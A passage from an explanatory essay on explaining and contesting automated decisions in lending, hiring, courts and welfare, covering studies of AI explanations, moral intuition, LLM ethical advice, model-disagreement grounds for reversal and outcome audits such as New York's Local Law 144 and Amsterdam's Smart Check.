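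iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a study in which written explanations from language models made people less likely to override bad recommendations, because they read the persuasive text instead of checking the answer. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, which appears to describe the same research, adds that the harm was greatest when the model recommended rejecting a proposal. Evaluators who saw a persuasive explanation turned down more proposals that an expert panel thought worth pursuing. For loans or benefits, the equivalent mistake would be refusing people who should have been accepted.

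### Explanations that make people less likely to appeal

If an explanation persuades people whether or not a decision is sound, it may stop them from challenging unsound ones. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine losing a court case that a judge had decided with help from AI. Some learned how the AI worked, others learned how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest received no explanation. ResponseSource's November 2026 press release, *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, reports the results on a seven-point scale. With an explanation, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 to 4.22 and emotional trust from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 among those who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 among those who learned how it had reached its recommendation.

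The researchers attribute most of the gain in trust to people feeling that the court had treated them with respect. This is a good reason to explain rulings, because people who lose in court have an interest in respectful treatment as well as in the result. Participants also remained fairly willing to appeal, with average scores above the middle of the scale. But the reported results compare rulings with and without explanations, not correct rulings with mistaken ones, so they do not show whether explanations discourage people with weak grounds for appeal or people with strong ones.

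Suppose that 1,000 people lose their cases, that 100 of them should have won, and that every appeal against a mistaken ruling succeeds.

| | Appeals by the 900 who rightly lost | Appeals by the 100 who wrongly lost | Total appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Explanation that reassures everyone | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Explanation that reveals mistakes | 315 | 85 | 400 |

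Both explanations reduce appeals by a fifth, but the reassuring one leaves ten more injustices uncorrected than no explanation would, while the informative one leaves 35 fewer. A court that measured only trust and the number of appeals could not tell which kind of explanation it was using. To find out, researchers would have to give some participants a ruling with a detectable error and see whether the explanation made those participants more likely to appeal.

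*Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* distinguishes two reasons for letting people contest a ruling: it corrects errors, and it respects their dignity. An explanation that calms people without informing them can seem to serve their dignity only until they find out how it works. A person who learned that the court had chosen its explanation to discourage appeals would hardly feel respected.

People also distinguish between being informed and being able to object. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita Semperena, Draws and colleagues, 2023) describes a study in which 267 people considered an imaginary loan application. Explanations improved participants' view of how fairly the bank had informed them, while a chance to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer. The study found no evidence that human oversight affected either view.

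Like the Dublin researchers, they relied on imagined decisions. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations of AI in the UK justice system, found no study of the effects on individuals whose cases were sorted, advised on or decided with the help of AI. Someone who might lose her home has much more reason to study an explanation carefully than a volunteer in a ten-minute survey, but she may be too distressed to take it in. So it is hard to know whether real litigants would be more or less easily reassured than volunteers.

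### What people choose when they cannot have both

People say they want explanations, but many would give them up for greater accuracy. Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with a total of 2,475 people who were not AI experts. Participants valued AI systems whose decisions they could understand, especially when the stakes were high or the system distributed something scarce. But when they had to trade understanding against accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations.

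After much longer discussion, two citizens' juries in the UK reached a more divided view, which Sabine van der Veer and colleagues reported in 2021. Each jury had 18 members of the public, who met for five days and compared systems that differed in accuracy and explainability. The jurors preferred accuracy in two healthcare cases, but gave explanations equal or greater weight in two other cases, one of which was choosing between job applicants. Cheon and Lazar distinguish medicine from other decisions in a similar way. Thirty-six people are too few to measure public opinion precisely, but unlike most survey respondents, they had time to question experts and think about their answers.

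In both studies, the organisers told people how accurate each system was. Real patients and applicants don't get reliable accuracy figures unless somebody tests the system properly and publishes the results. Preferring accuracy therefore also means preferring good testing, and it doesn't justify an institution in offering neither tests nor explanations. These preferences also rest on the assumption that accuracy and explanation conflict, which is often untrue.

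Jurors who favoured explanations hoped that they would help people find and correct biases in the system. The experiments on fairness suggest that lay people can do this when a model openly uses race or gender, but need more information when it uses a proxy for either. Jurors also wanted explanations that would let people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, which is close to what Vredenburgh calls a causal explanation. The loan experiments showed people which facts had changed a model's estimate, but not what a borrower could do to become more likely to repay, so they did not test explanations of this kind.

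## When intuition deserves trust

People who call an automated decision absurd, as many would call the pear rule, are often making two judgements, one about facts and one about values. Selbst and Barocas observe that both usually rest on intuition. Intuitions about facts can be badly wrong, as the hospital algorithm shows, but some intuitions are very good. Psychologists broadly agree on when to trust intuitions about facts, while philosophers still disagree on how far to trust intuitions about values.

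### Two conditions for skilled intuition

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to settle when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition went wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters and other experts who relied on it successfully. They expected to disagree on many things but agreed on most of them.

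They treat intuition as recognition. Something in a situation matches a pattern in memory, and an answer comes to mind without the person knowing what prompted it. For example, nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive. At first they couldn't explain how, but when researchers asked about particular cases, the nurses described a range of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults.

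Skill like this develops only under two conditions:

- The environment is regular enough. There are stable relationships between signs that a person could notice and what happens next.
- The person has had a chance to learn those relationships, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

A regular environment can still be uncertain. A good poker player loses many hands, but the best bets reliably improve her chances, so she can learn to recognise them. Nobody can learn to recognise which shares will rise, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted a rise.

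People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein repeat a story about an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he spread the disease and his predictions kept coming true.

The doctor presumably felt sure of himself, and so did Kahneman when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. The training school's results showed that his assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Kahneman and Klein conclude that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. Checking whether the two conditions hold is safer.

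### A loan officer, a clinician and a member of the public

Kahneman and Klein use personal loans as an example of work that algorithms should take over, because few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak. An experienced loan officer may still have a strong sense of who will repay. Suppose that 8 per cent of borrowers who have recently moved house default, compared with 5 per cent of the rest. An officer who approves 200 loans a year, 40 of them to recent movers, will see about three of those 40 default, when two would default at the 5 per cent rate. She can't learn anything from one extra default. A bank that makes 100,000 loans in the same proportions will see 1,600 defaults among 20,000 movers instead of 1,000, a difference it can easily detect.

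The officer also gets slow and incomplete feedback. A loan may take years to go bad and, like the bank, she never learns whether the people she refused would have repaid. If she distrusts young men and refuses all of them, her decisions will never show her whether she was wrong.

Kahneman and Klein add that algorithms have made lending fairer, because race and sex no longer improperly influence the decision. They are too confident, since the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients without using race. But their point about prediction doesn't depend on the claim about lending.

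Clinicians are in a better position. Kahneman and Klein count medicine as a fairly regular environment, and the nurses clearly had a real skill. But professionals are usually skilled at only some of their tasks, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". They cite a review by William Grove and colleagues of 136 comparisons between human judgement and mechanical prediction, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology. The mechanical method did better in 63, the two did about equally well in 65, and people did better in 8. The mechanical method did much better at some tasks, including diagnosing throat infections and predicting suicide attempts.

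So if a nurse feels that a baby is ill but a computer rates it as low risk, her feeling is a good reason to examine the baby again. Noticing that a case doesn't fit the usual pattern is part of expertise. Her feeling that the computer is generally reliable deserves much less weight, as the sepsis alarm showed, because judging an algorithm is a different task from judging whether a baby is ill.

A member of the public who reads about one automated decision doesn't meet the second condition. She has seen a single case and no outcome, so even if the environment is regular, she has had no opportunity to learn it. An answer may still come to mind because she has replaced a hard question with an easier one. Kahneman and Klein describe how people asked to guess the university grades of a student who read fluently at four tend to choose grades as impressive as her early reading, although the two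 are only weakly related. Similarly, someone who wonders whether a rule predicts default may instead ask whether she can think of a story that connects them. Her answer could be right, but it adds almost nothing to what a test would show.

### The case against moral intuitions

These conditions are hard to apply to values, because no blood test or missed payment shows that a moral judgement was mistaken. Critics of moral intuition therefore examine what it responds to. Their main evidence comes from two imaginary cases that philosophers have debated for decades. In one, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and you can switch it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people approve of throwing the switch. In the other, you are on a footbridge above the track, and the only way to save the five is to push a very large stranger into the trolley's path. Most people think this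 is wrong, even though it would also kill one person to save five.

Many philosophers have looked for a principle that justifies the different answers, but the psychologist Joshua Greene looked for their cause. He found that cases like the footbridge produced more activity in brain areas associated with emotion. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), Singer adds an evolutionary explanation. For most of human history, people could only hurt one another at close quarters, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so we developed a strong emotional response to these acts but not to throwing a railway switch.

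Singer and Greene conclude that we should give the reaction to the footbridge little weight. The philosopher Selim Berker thinks that several versions of their case fail quickly. It isn't enough to point out that an intuition is emotional, for instance, because emotions may be a good way of noticing what matters. Nor is it enough that an intuition evolved, because our abilities in mathematics and science presumably have an evolutionary basis too. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, sets out what he considers the best version in four steps:

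1. The emotional response behind judgements such as the one about the footbridge depends on whether a harm is "personal", meaning roughly that one person inflicts it directly on another.
2. Whether a harm is personal in this sense makes no moral difference.
3. So these judgements respond to something that makes no moral difference.
4. So they carry no real weight, unlike judgements in favour of whatever saves the most lives.

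Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it discredits a belief by explaining why people hold it. Singer defends the second step by saying that it doesn't matter at all whether a killer used a method available a million years ago or one invented in the last two centuries.

The best evidence for the first step comes from an experiment that Greene and colleagues published in 2009. They gave separate groups of people different versions of the footbridge case and asked whether the action was morally acceptable. Greene (2010), in *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker*, a reply he describes as a work in progress, gives the results:

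| How the stranger ends up on the track | Share who approved |
|---|---|
| You push him with your hands | 31% |
| You push him with a pole | 33% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch next to him | 59% |
| You open a trapdoor with a switch somewhere else | 63% |

Touching the stranger or being close to him made almost no difference to approval, but pushing him roughly halved it. But 37 per cent of people objected even to using the distant switch, so the dislike of pushing explains only part of the resistance. Greene reports that people also care whether a death is the means of saving others or a side effect, a distinction many philosophers believe matters. He would soften the argument's last step to say that the findings cast doubt on these judgements without showing that they are worthless.

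### Deciding which features matter

Berker objects mainly to the second step, because no experiment can show that pushing makes no moral difference. Singer and Greene have to rely on a moral intuition to judge that. Berker concludes that the brain scans add nothing to the argument, which would be just as convincing without the word "emotional".

He has other doubts too. It is hard to say exactly which feature people respond to, and once correctly described, that feature may no longer seem irrelevant. Opponents can also reverse the argument and say that people who simply count lives are ignoring something important, such as the fact that the stranger is a separate person with a life of his own, not a container of well-being to be traded against others.

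Greene answers with an example about juries. Research shows that a defendant's race affects the decisions of American juries in death-penalty cases. To conclude that these decisions are unfair, one also needs the premise that race should make no difference, which rests on moral judgement. But the research still contributes something, because without it nobody would know that the juries were breaking a rule they accept. Greene thinks the footbridge argument has the same structure. Hardly anybody, whatever their moral theory, believes that pushing matters in itself, so he isn't assuming what he wants to prove.

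This is a good answer to the charge that evidence plays no part, though Greene accepts that the evidence need not come from brain scans. He is less convincing about whether counting lives is any more reliable. He says people who judge by results look only at the number of deaths, which shows that they are not swayed by whether someone is pushed. But Berker's imagined opponent complains that these people disregard too much.

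The exchange also shows that a debunking argument can discredit some moral intuitions only by relying on others, because it needs at least one moral judgement as a premise. Singer comes close to admitting this. He allows that the belief that five deaths are worse than one may itself be an intuition, but he considers it a rational one that evolution did not produce, which Berker finds hard to believe.

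Greene later moved closer to Kahneman and Klein. In *The rat-a-gorical imperative* (2017), he puts more weight on learning and less on inherited instinct. He argues that a good moral intuition requires experience of similar cases and feedback that reflects the values one actually holds. He compares people with a laboratory rat that has learned to press a lever for food. If researchers let the rat eat until it is full and then return it to the cage, it may keep pressing, because it has attached a good feeling to the lever rather than to the result. Moral habits can likewise outlast the circumstances that made them useful.

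Greene trusts intuition about ordinary dealings within a group. He trusts it much less in very unusual situations and in disputes between groups, whose members have each learned to favour their own side. The philosopher Peter Railton is more optimistic, and stresses that an intuition can draw on a great deal of experience. Greene says they agree about the mechanism and differ mainly in emphasis.

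People learn what fair treatment is from dealing with individual officials, shopkeepers and employers, but a single automated model can make decisions for many institutions at once. Customers of a loan officer who is prejudiced against pear buyers could go elsewhere, but if every lender bought the same model and it scored pear buyers lower, they might find no one willing to lend to them. Someone who judges the model by picturing the loan officer may therefore object too little. That would be an error about values, which better data on repayment could not correct.

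### Adjusting principles and judgements to each other

If some moral intuitions are mistaken but nobody can reject them all, people need a way to decide which to keep. The best-known proposal is reflective equilibrium, which Rawls described in *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. People start with considered judgements about particular cases and look for principles that fit them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, they revise whichever is less credible, and continue until their principles and judgements agree. Singer explains that Rawls had science in mind, where researchers usually prefer the theory that best fits the data but sometimes decide an observation must be wrong.

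Suppose a regulator begins with the principle that a lender may use any information that predicts repayment. She then learns that a bank refused a man because his brothers had defaulted, and she is confident that this was wrong. She changes the principle so that lenders may consider only the applicant's own conduct. But this would stop a bank from considering that an applicant's employer is about to close, and it seems reasonable to her for a bank to consider that. She could revise the principle again, perhaps by allowing facts that directly affect the applicant's ability to pay. Or she could decide that she was wrong about the employer, because workers shouldn't lose credit as well as their jobs. Her intuitions count as evidence throughout, but she can give up any of them.

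Singer has long been suspicious of this method. Unlike a scientific theory, which has to explain observations, a moral theory has to tell people what to do, and the right one might contradict most of what they now believe. Their judgements may be left over from a tradition they no longer accept. Singer suggests, for example, that Christianity still shapes many former believers' intuitions about suicide and euthanasia. A theory built to match such intuitions would only preserve them.

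The philosopher Norman Daniels defends a wider version, in which people must also consider any reason to distrust a judgement, including evidence about where it came from. Singer has no objection to this version if it allows people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs, but he thinks that would make it almost empty, because it would rule nothing out.

The wider method doesn't guarantee agreement, since two careful people could start from different judgements and each reach a consistent set of views. But under this method, if the regulator drops a judgement because it came from her upbringing, she has to ask whether the judgements she keeps came from there too. Singer's argument can be read as an example of the method. He gives up the judgement about the footbridge because it conflicts with one he finds more credible, and uses evidence about its origin to explain why.

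### Advice that people rate highly

People who distrust ordinary moral intuitions might hope that a language model could provide better ones, and several studies seem to support this. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed just under 300 American adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an action was or wasn't wrong. An undergraduate on an introductory philosophy course had written one passage in each pair, and GPT-4 had written the other. The researchers had chosen the best of the students' answers. Before learning that a computer was involved, participants rated GPT-4's reasoning higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

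Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o with a stronger opponent, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who answers readers' dilemmas in The New York Times column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas and found the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate than Appiah's. The ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

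These ratings show which advice people liked. To show that it was correct, the researchers would have needed to know the right answers independently of the raters' opinions. Designers of an experiment on hotel reviews can know which reviews are fake, but nobody has a similar way to check answers to the dilemmas in "The Ethicist". When participants called advice "morally correct", they were reporting the same intuitions whose reliability is in question, and they never found out what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

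People may prefer one moral explanation to another for reasons that have little to do with the verdict. In one pair of passages that Aharoni and colleagues used, a student and GPT-4 both said it was wrong for a man who wanted money for drugs to hold a stranger at gunpoint. The student's reason was that the man had hurt somebody innocent, while GPT-4 referred to the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy". A reader can prefer GPT-4's passage without thinking that the student reached the wrong conclusion. A published response, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes GPT-4's higher ratings to style.

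Style may not be the whole explanation. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing to imitate and used only dilemmas published after the model's release. People who didn't know who had written each piece of advice found the model's more useful in 57 per cent of direct comparisons. The figure was 59.6 per cent among lay people, 51.3 per cent among business students and 55.5 per cent among a small panel of academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, though the panel's preference could easily be chance.

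In a second experiment, Meincke and colleagues varied what 642 participants knew. Before reading any advice, 72.6 per cent preferred to hear from a human. Among those who read both answers and knew who wrote each, 53.2 per cent preferred the human's, compared with 46.3 per cent of those who weren't told. The advice was the same, so its quality can't explain the gap. Meincke and colleagues nevertheless conclude from usefulness ratings that the model's advice is of high quality, which goes further than their evidence supports.

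It would be more informative to test whether a model judges consistently. Researchers could change a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a person's race, and see whether the advice changes. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) notes that current research suggests models are better at discussing moral concepts than at applying them consistently in decisions. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but a higher approval rating would not be enough to show it. If a welfare office defended a decision on the grounds that people liked a chatbot's justification for it, the office would have shown only that the justification was persuasive.

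### A rule that seems creepy

Suppose the bank drops its pear rule and starts buying location data from a phone app. Its new model lowers the score of anyone whose phone is often away from home after midnight. An applicant finds this out and calls it creepy.

She may mean partly that her evenings can't have anything to do with whether she repays a loan. The bank can check that against past borrowers whose records it held back for testing. Suppose there are 10,000 of them. Of the 2,000 who were often out late, 240 defaulted, or 12 per cent. Of the other 8,000, 400 defaulted, or 5 per cent. The rule does predict default, so she was wrong, though she had no experience from which she could have known better.

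She may also mean that a bank has no right to track where she goes at night. Even good test results don't resolve this objection. The bank might predict default even better by reading her messages, but that wouldn't make reading them acceptable.

A sceptic could still try to debunk her reaction, by suggesting that she dislikes the rule only because it is unfamiliar. She can examine this in the way that Greene examined the footbridge, by changing one feature at a time:

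| | The link to repayment is strange | The link to repayment is familiar |
|---|---|---|
| **The bank tracks her phone** | She is often out after midnight | She travels to a workplace every weekday |
| **The bank uses only her application form** | She filled it in using capital letters | She stated her income |

She is reacting to the tracking if she objects only to the two rules in the top row, and to the strangeness if she objects only to the two in the left-hand column. Many people would probably object to three of the four, which would suggest that both features matter to them.

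Berker would point out that the table doesn't show which of the two features ought to matter. She has to judge that herself, and then check whether her answer fits her other beliefs. Most people would agree that intrusion matters. Strangeness seems less important, but a strange rule may also be one that an applicant could never have guessed, and so could not plan to satisfy. Vredenburgh counts the ability to plan among the interests that a right to explanation protects. If that is what bothers her, she can say so, and the bank could meet her objection by publishing the rule, whereas it could meet an objection to tracking only by giving up the data.

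The arguments therefore support distrusting lay intuition about whether a rule works, but not about whether it is ethical. A lay person's feeling that a rule couldn't possibly work, or that it obviously does, is weak evidence because she has had no chance to learn from outcomes. Her feeling that the rule wrongs somebody is evidence about whether it is ethical, although she may have to revise that feeling. When she says only that a decision makes no sense, she could mean that the rule doesn't work or that it wrongs somebody, and the bank has to find out which before it can answer her properly.

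## Grounds for judging a decision other than intuition

An applicant's intuition is a poor guide to whether a bank's rule works, so she needs other evidence to show that her refusal was a mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that a strange-looking explanation of the model seldom shows that a particular decision was wrong. There is better evidence, but the bank holds much of it. Other methods judge the whole system instead of one decision, and most of them need experts.

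### Three decisions about one applicant

Freiesleben and colleagues compare the bank's decision with the two standards from the first section, both of which the bank itself accepts: whether the applicant would repay (y = 1 if so), and whether her true probability of repaying, p(x), is above the cut-off τ. The bank knows neither y nor p(x). It has only the features on file, x̃, which may contain mistakes, and its model's estimate, p̂. With 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the three decisions are:

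- the correct decision: d* = y
- the decision her features warrant: d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, otherwise 0
- the actual decision: d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, otherwise 0

A rejected loan applicant's strongest ground for reversing the decision is that she would have repaid, which would make the rejection wrong. Her next strongest is that her features warranted approval. It is weaker evidence if the model gives a similar applicant the wrong decision, or if it misestimates a similar applicant's probability of repaying but the decision is still correct.

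If a refused applicant's record is accurate, a mistake about what her features warrant is also a mistake about someone in her neighbourhood, because she is in it. A wrong decision also always involves a wrong probability. But a mistake about someone in her neighbourhood may not be about her, and a wrong probability may still lead to the right decision. Almost every model makes errors somewhere, so finding one nearby doesn't show that the bank should reverse her refusal.

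### When an explanation clashes with intuition

People judge explanations by rules of thumb, and Freiesleben and colleagues examine three:

- Continuity: applicants with nearly identical features should get the same decision.
- Monotonicity: a change for the better, such as a higher income, should never lower an applicant's chances.
- Reasons: certain facts are enough to settle the decision.

All three rules of thumb have exceptions. A bank may lend to someone aged 18 and refuse someone aged 17, and heavy debts can outweigh a high salary. Even if the applicant's rule of thumb is right in her case, she may be unable to show that the bank misjudged her.

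The German applicant from the first section asked for 1,344 and was unsuccessful, but the same model would have approved a request for 1,382. This breaks both of the first two rules, since the requests are almost identical and the larger one did better. Suppose the cut-off is 0.70. The true probabilities could be either of these:

| Chance of repaying 1,344 | Chance of repaying 1,382 | The model's mistake |
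|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | 0.61 | Approving the larger loan |
| 0.75 | 0.74 | Refusing the smaller loan |

The applicant would get the same explanation in both cases and would be right to find it odd. But in the first case the refusal is correct, and a consistent bank would refuse the larger request too. The proof for the continuity rule works the same way. If two applications deserve the same decision and get different ones, one decision must be wrong, but the explanation doesn't show which.

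A violation of monotonicity can be even less informative. Freiesleben and colleagues imagine a single feature x between 0 and 1, a true probability equal to x and a cut-off of 0.5. Their model estimates 2x for values below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for the rest. At x = 0.6 the estimate falls as x rises, when it should rise too, and LIME would report this accurately. Yet the model correctly approves every applicant with x between 0.5 and 0.7, even though its probability estimates are wrong.

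Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, instead criticizes LIME because anyone who challenges its explanation is challenging an approximation of the model. That is true, but the example shows that even a perfect approximation would not be enough.

The result is less convincing for the reasons rule. If certain facts are sufficient for approval and the applicant has them, refusing her is a mistake by definition. Freiesleben and colleagues avoid this in their counterexample by choosing an applicant whom the rule doesn't cover. In practice, such a clash can be limited. In their German data, one model refused all 83 past borrowers who shared a certain current-account status and wanted loans of more than 31 months, and a rule that people with enough savings should get long loans covered ten of them. If that rule is right, it gives those ten a good case but doesn't help the other 73.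 An applicant would also have to show that the rule is right, which takes evidence about past borrowers.

Intuition can still be a reason to review a decision. Huang and Grote distinguish information good enough to start a review from information good enough to overturn a decision. The German applicant's explanation does not meet the second standard, but it could reasonably meet the first, because a bank can re-examine a file with little effort.

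### Three stronger grounds

Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that they think can justify a reversal. The first is disagreement among equally good models. Developers make many arbitrary choices, including the random numbers that start the training. Suppose a bank trains 100 models in the same way, varying only such choices, and all of them do equally well in tests. Sixty refuse the applicant and 40 approve her. If her features warrant refusal, 40 models are wrong about her, and if they warrant approval, 60 are wrong. So, assuming that the bank has her data right,

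P(the bank's procedure picks a model that is wrong about her) ≥ min(share approving, share refusing) = 0.40

This is not the probability that refusing her was wrong, because if her features warrant refusal, the refusal was right however many other models would have approved her. The disagreement shows that an arbitrary choice helped decide her case, which is a good reason for the bank to seek more information about her but a weaker reason to simply approve the loan. Agreement would not prove the bank right either, because 100 models trained on the same poor records can all make the same mistake. The applicant can't run this test herself, since she has neither the data nor the models.

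A simpler ground is that the decision used wrong data about the person. A bank that searches public records might reject an applicant because of a court judgment against someone else with the same name. If she proves the mistake and the model approves her once the data are corrected, the bank can hardly defend the refusal by its own standards. She needs to see her record and have the bank rerun the decision, but she doesn't need training in statistics. Correcting her data won't reveal mistakes in the rule the model applies.

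The third ground is evidence that the model did not use. A student whose essay is flagged by a cheating detection program might produce handwritten notes, early drafts and a version history. This evidence can clear the student even if the program's result was correct given the features it had. Freiesleben and colleagues appeal to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle of total evidence, under which people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have.

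They also offer a proof that a perfect predictor makes no more mistakes on average when it has more evidence. As they state it, the proof holds only for a cut-off of one half. Suppose a bank approves applicants who have at least a 70 per cent chance of repaying, and 100 applicants each have a 75 per cent chance. It approves them all, and 25 default. New evidence then divides them into 50 with a 90 per cent chance and 50 with a 60 per cent chance. The bank approves the first group, 5 of whom default, and refuses the second, 30 of whom would have repaid, so its mistakes rise from 25 to 35. It is still better off by its own standards. A 70 per cent cut-off makes sense if a default costs the bank 7 for every 3 it loses by refusing a good borrower, and on those figures its losses fall from 175 to 125.

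The bank has no model that can weigh new evidence, so the applicant has to argue that it changes her chances enough, and somebody at the bank has to be willing to listen. Freiesleben and colleagues assume that both sides want an accurate decision, and they leave open who should mediate if either side does not.

They also deliberately set aside objections to the rule itself. A woman refused a loan under the pear rule might get it by showing that she has paid her rent on time for ten years, but the bank would still apply the rule to everyone else.

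### Letting people question the model

A counterfactual explanation can expose some wrongs that the bank's own standards don't cover. If a model would have given a man an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he can object that his race should have made no difference, without showing that the model predicted badly. Huang and Grote think this one counterfactual can be enough to demand a review, even if the model treats racial groups equally on average.

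The employer may never give him that statement, though, because many counterfactuals are true of the same decision. It could instead tell him that a doctorate would have got him the interview. The harmful combination of features may also be hard to find. A rejected woman might also have been rejected as a white woman or as a man of her own race, but not as a white man. With ten features that an employer must not use, each with one alternative value, there are 1,023 combinations of changes to check.

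Counterfactuals are also unreliable for finding other errors. Huang and Grote describe a vegan whom a model rates as likely to suffer chronic fatigue, because vegan diets often contain little iron. He has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that often gives patients too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. A counterfactual about his diet would help him only if he knew all this. In another example, a bank refuses a mortgage because it has the applicant's ratio of debt to income wrong. She would notice if the explanation happened to mention the ratio, but showing her the record would be much simpler.

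Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people question the model themselves. Kyle Behm, for example, could have asked whether a better personality score would have got him an interview, and then whether his race mattered. This would stop employers from choosing only the explanations that suit them. The number of questions would have to be limited, because someone who could ask as many as they liked might reconstruct the model or work out private facts about other people. A caseworker, as in Vredenburgh's proposal, would help people decide what to ask, including about factors they hadn't considered.

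The proposal would help less with proxies than with features the model uses directly. The hospital algorithm had no input for race, so nobody could have checked how its result would change if a patient were of another race. Huang and Grote call their idea a pragmatic response, not a complete solution, and they have not tested it. They acknowledge that caseworkers cost money and that well-off people may be better at using what they learn to manipulate their scores.

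### Records of the choices behind a model

Some objections concern choices that a finished model doesn't reveal. Selbst and Barocas want developers to record their goals, the constraints they faced and the options they rejected. For example, one lender may want to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit and a third to reach people other banks overlook. The first would have its model predict default, while the second might have it predict the profit from each applicant.

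The records should also cover how the lender uses the predictions. A credit union might ask a loan officer to review everyone with a 40 to 60 per cent risk of default. A predatory lender could use the same predictions to find people in poor neighbourhoods who will accept very high interest rates. A reader could condemn that plan without knowing the model's rule.

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lawsuit over a credit model that uses social media data and rejects Black applicants disproportionately often. The engineer can't explain in court why the data predict default. The lender would lose under the rule Grimmelmann and Westreich propose. But the lender's records might show that the team also tried the model without social media data and found a wider racial gap. They might instead show that more obviously relevant data would have cost too much to collect. The first is a good reason to use social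 media data. The second is more doubtful, but a court could at least consider it.

Only people who may read such records can use them. Since 1970, American environmental law has required impact statements that the public can read and comment on in draft, and Selbst and Barocas suggest a similar statement for algorithms. The GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing but lets firms keep it private, so it mainly helps regulators. In both cases, developers write the records themselves, so they may leave out what embarrasses them, and they can't record choices they didn't notice making. Selbst and Barocas accept that some rules will remain hard to judge even with full documentation.

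### Counting outcomes by group

An outcome audit compares results between groups, which is the method Krishnan relies on to detect bias. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use some automated hiring tools to have them audited each year and publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. American regulators treat anything below 0.80 as a warning sign, though the city sets no minimum.

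Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.80, so the audits did turn up disparities worth investigating. But 83 per cent lacked the race or sex of some applicants, which makes the ratios uncertain. If a tool selected a people out of n in a group, and x further applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate could lie anywhere in the range

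a/(n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (a + x)/(n + x)

In the example above, suppose another 50 applicants didn't state their sex. If all were women, the selection rate for women could range from 40/150 to 90/150, and the impact ratio from 0.53 to 1.20. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70 per cent of the published ratios could be below 0.80 on this extreme assumption. The figure fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others.

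Some audits contained almost no information about real hiring, including one that used scores from a random number generator. Employers may rely on pooled data from other firms that use the same tool, so a company's audit may cover few or none of its own applicants. For tools that score candidates, the law requires auditors to count how many in each group score above the median, but an employer who interviews only the top 5 per cent could still exclude a group that does well on that measure. The law covers race and sex but not disability, so an audit would have missed Kyle Behm's complaint.

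Compliance with New York City's AI hiring law is also hard to establish. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so a missing audit does not prove that an employer broke it. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early study of the law, calls this result "null compliance". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective", partly because the city handled complaints badly and checked compliance inaccurately. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that Illinois has taken a more direct approach since January 2026, prohibiting the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions as well as requiring employers to notify people.

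New York's experience is better evidence against this law than against outcome audits in general. The hospital study was also an outcome audit, and it succeeded because researchers had complete records and chose what to compare.

### A city that followed the advice

Amsterdam used nearly all of these methods on one system. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city built Smart Check to flag welfare applications for investigation. More than half of the existing investigations found nothing wrong, and officials hoped to bother fewer innocent people. They chose a readable model with 15 inputs and left out nationality, sex and age. They also listed the system in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, where anyone could read about its purpose and the city's bias analysis.

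In the first bias test, in May 2022, the model was nearly twice as likely to flag an innocent applicant if the applicant had a non-Western nationality. Leaving out nationality had not prevented this. The team gave some past cases more weight and others less until the model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants equally often. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others.

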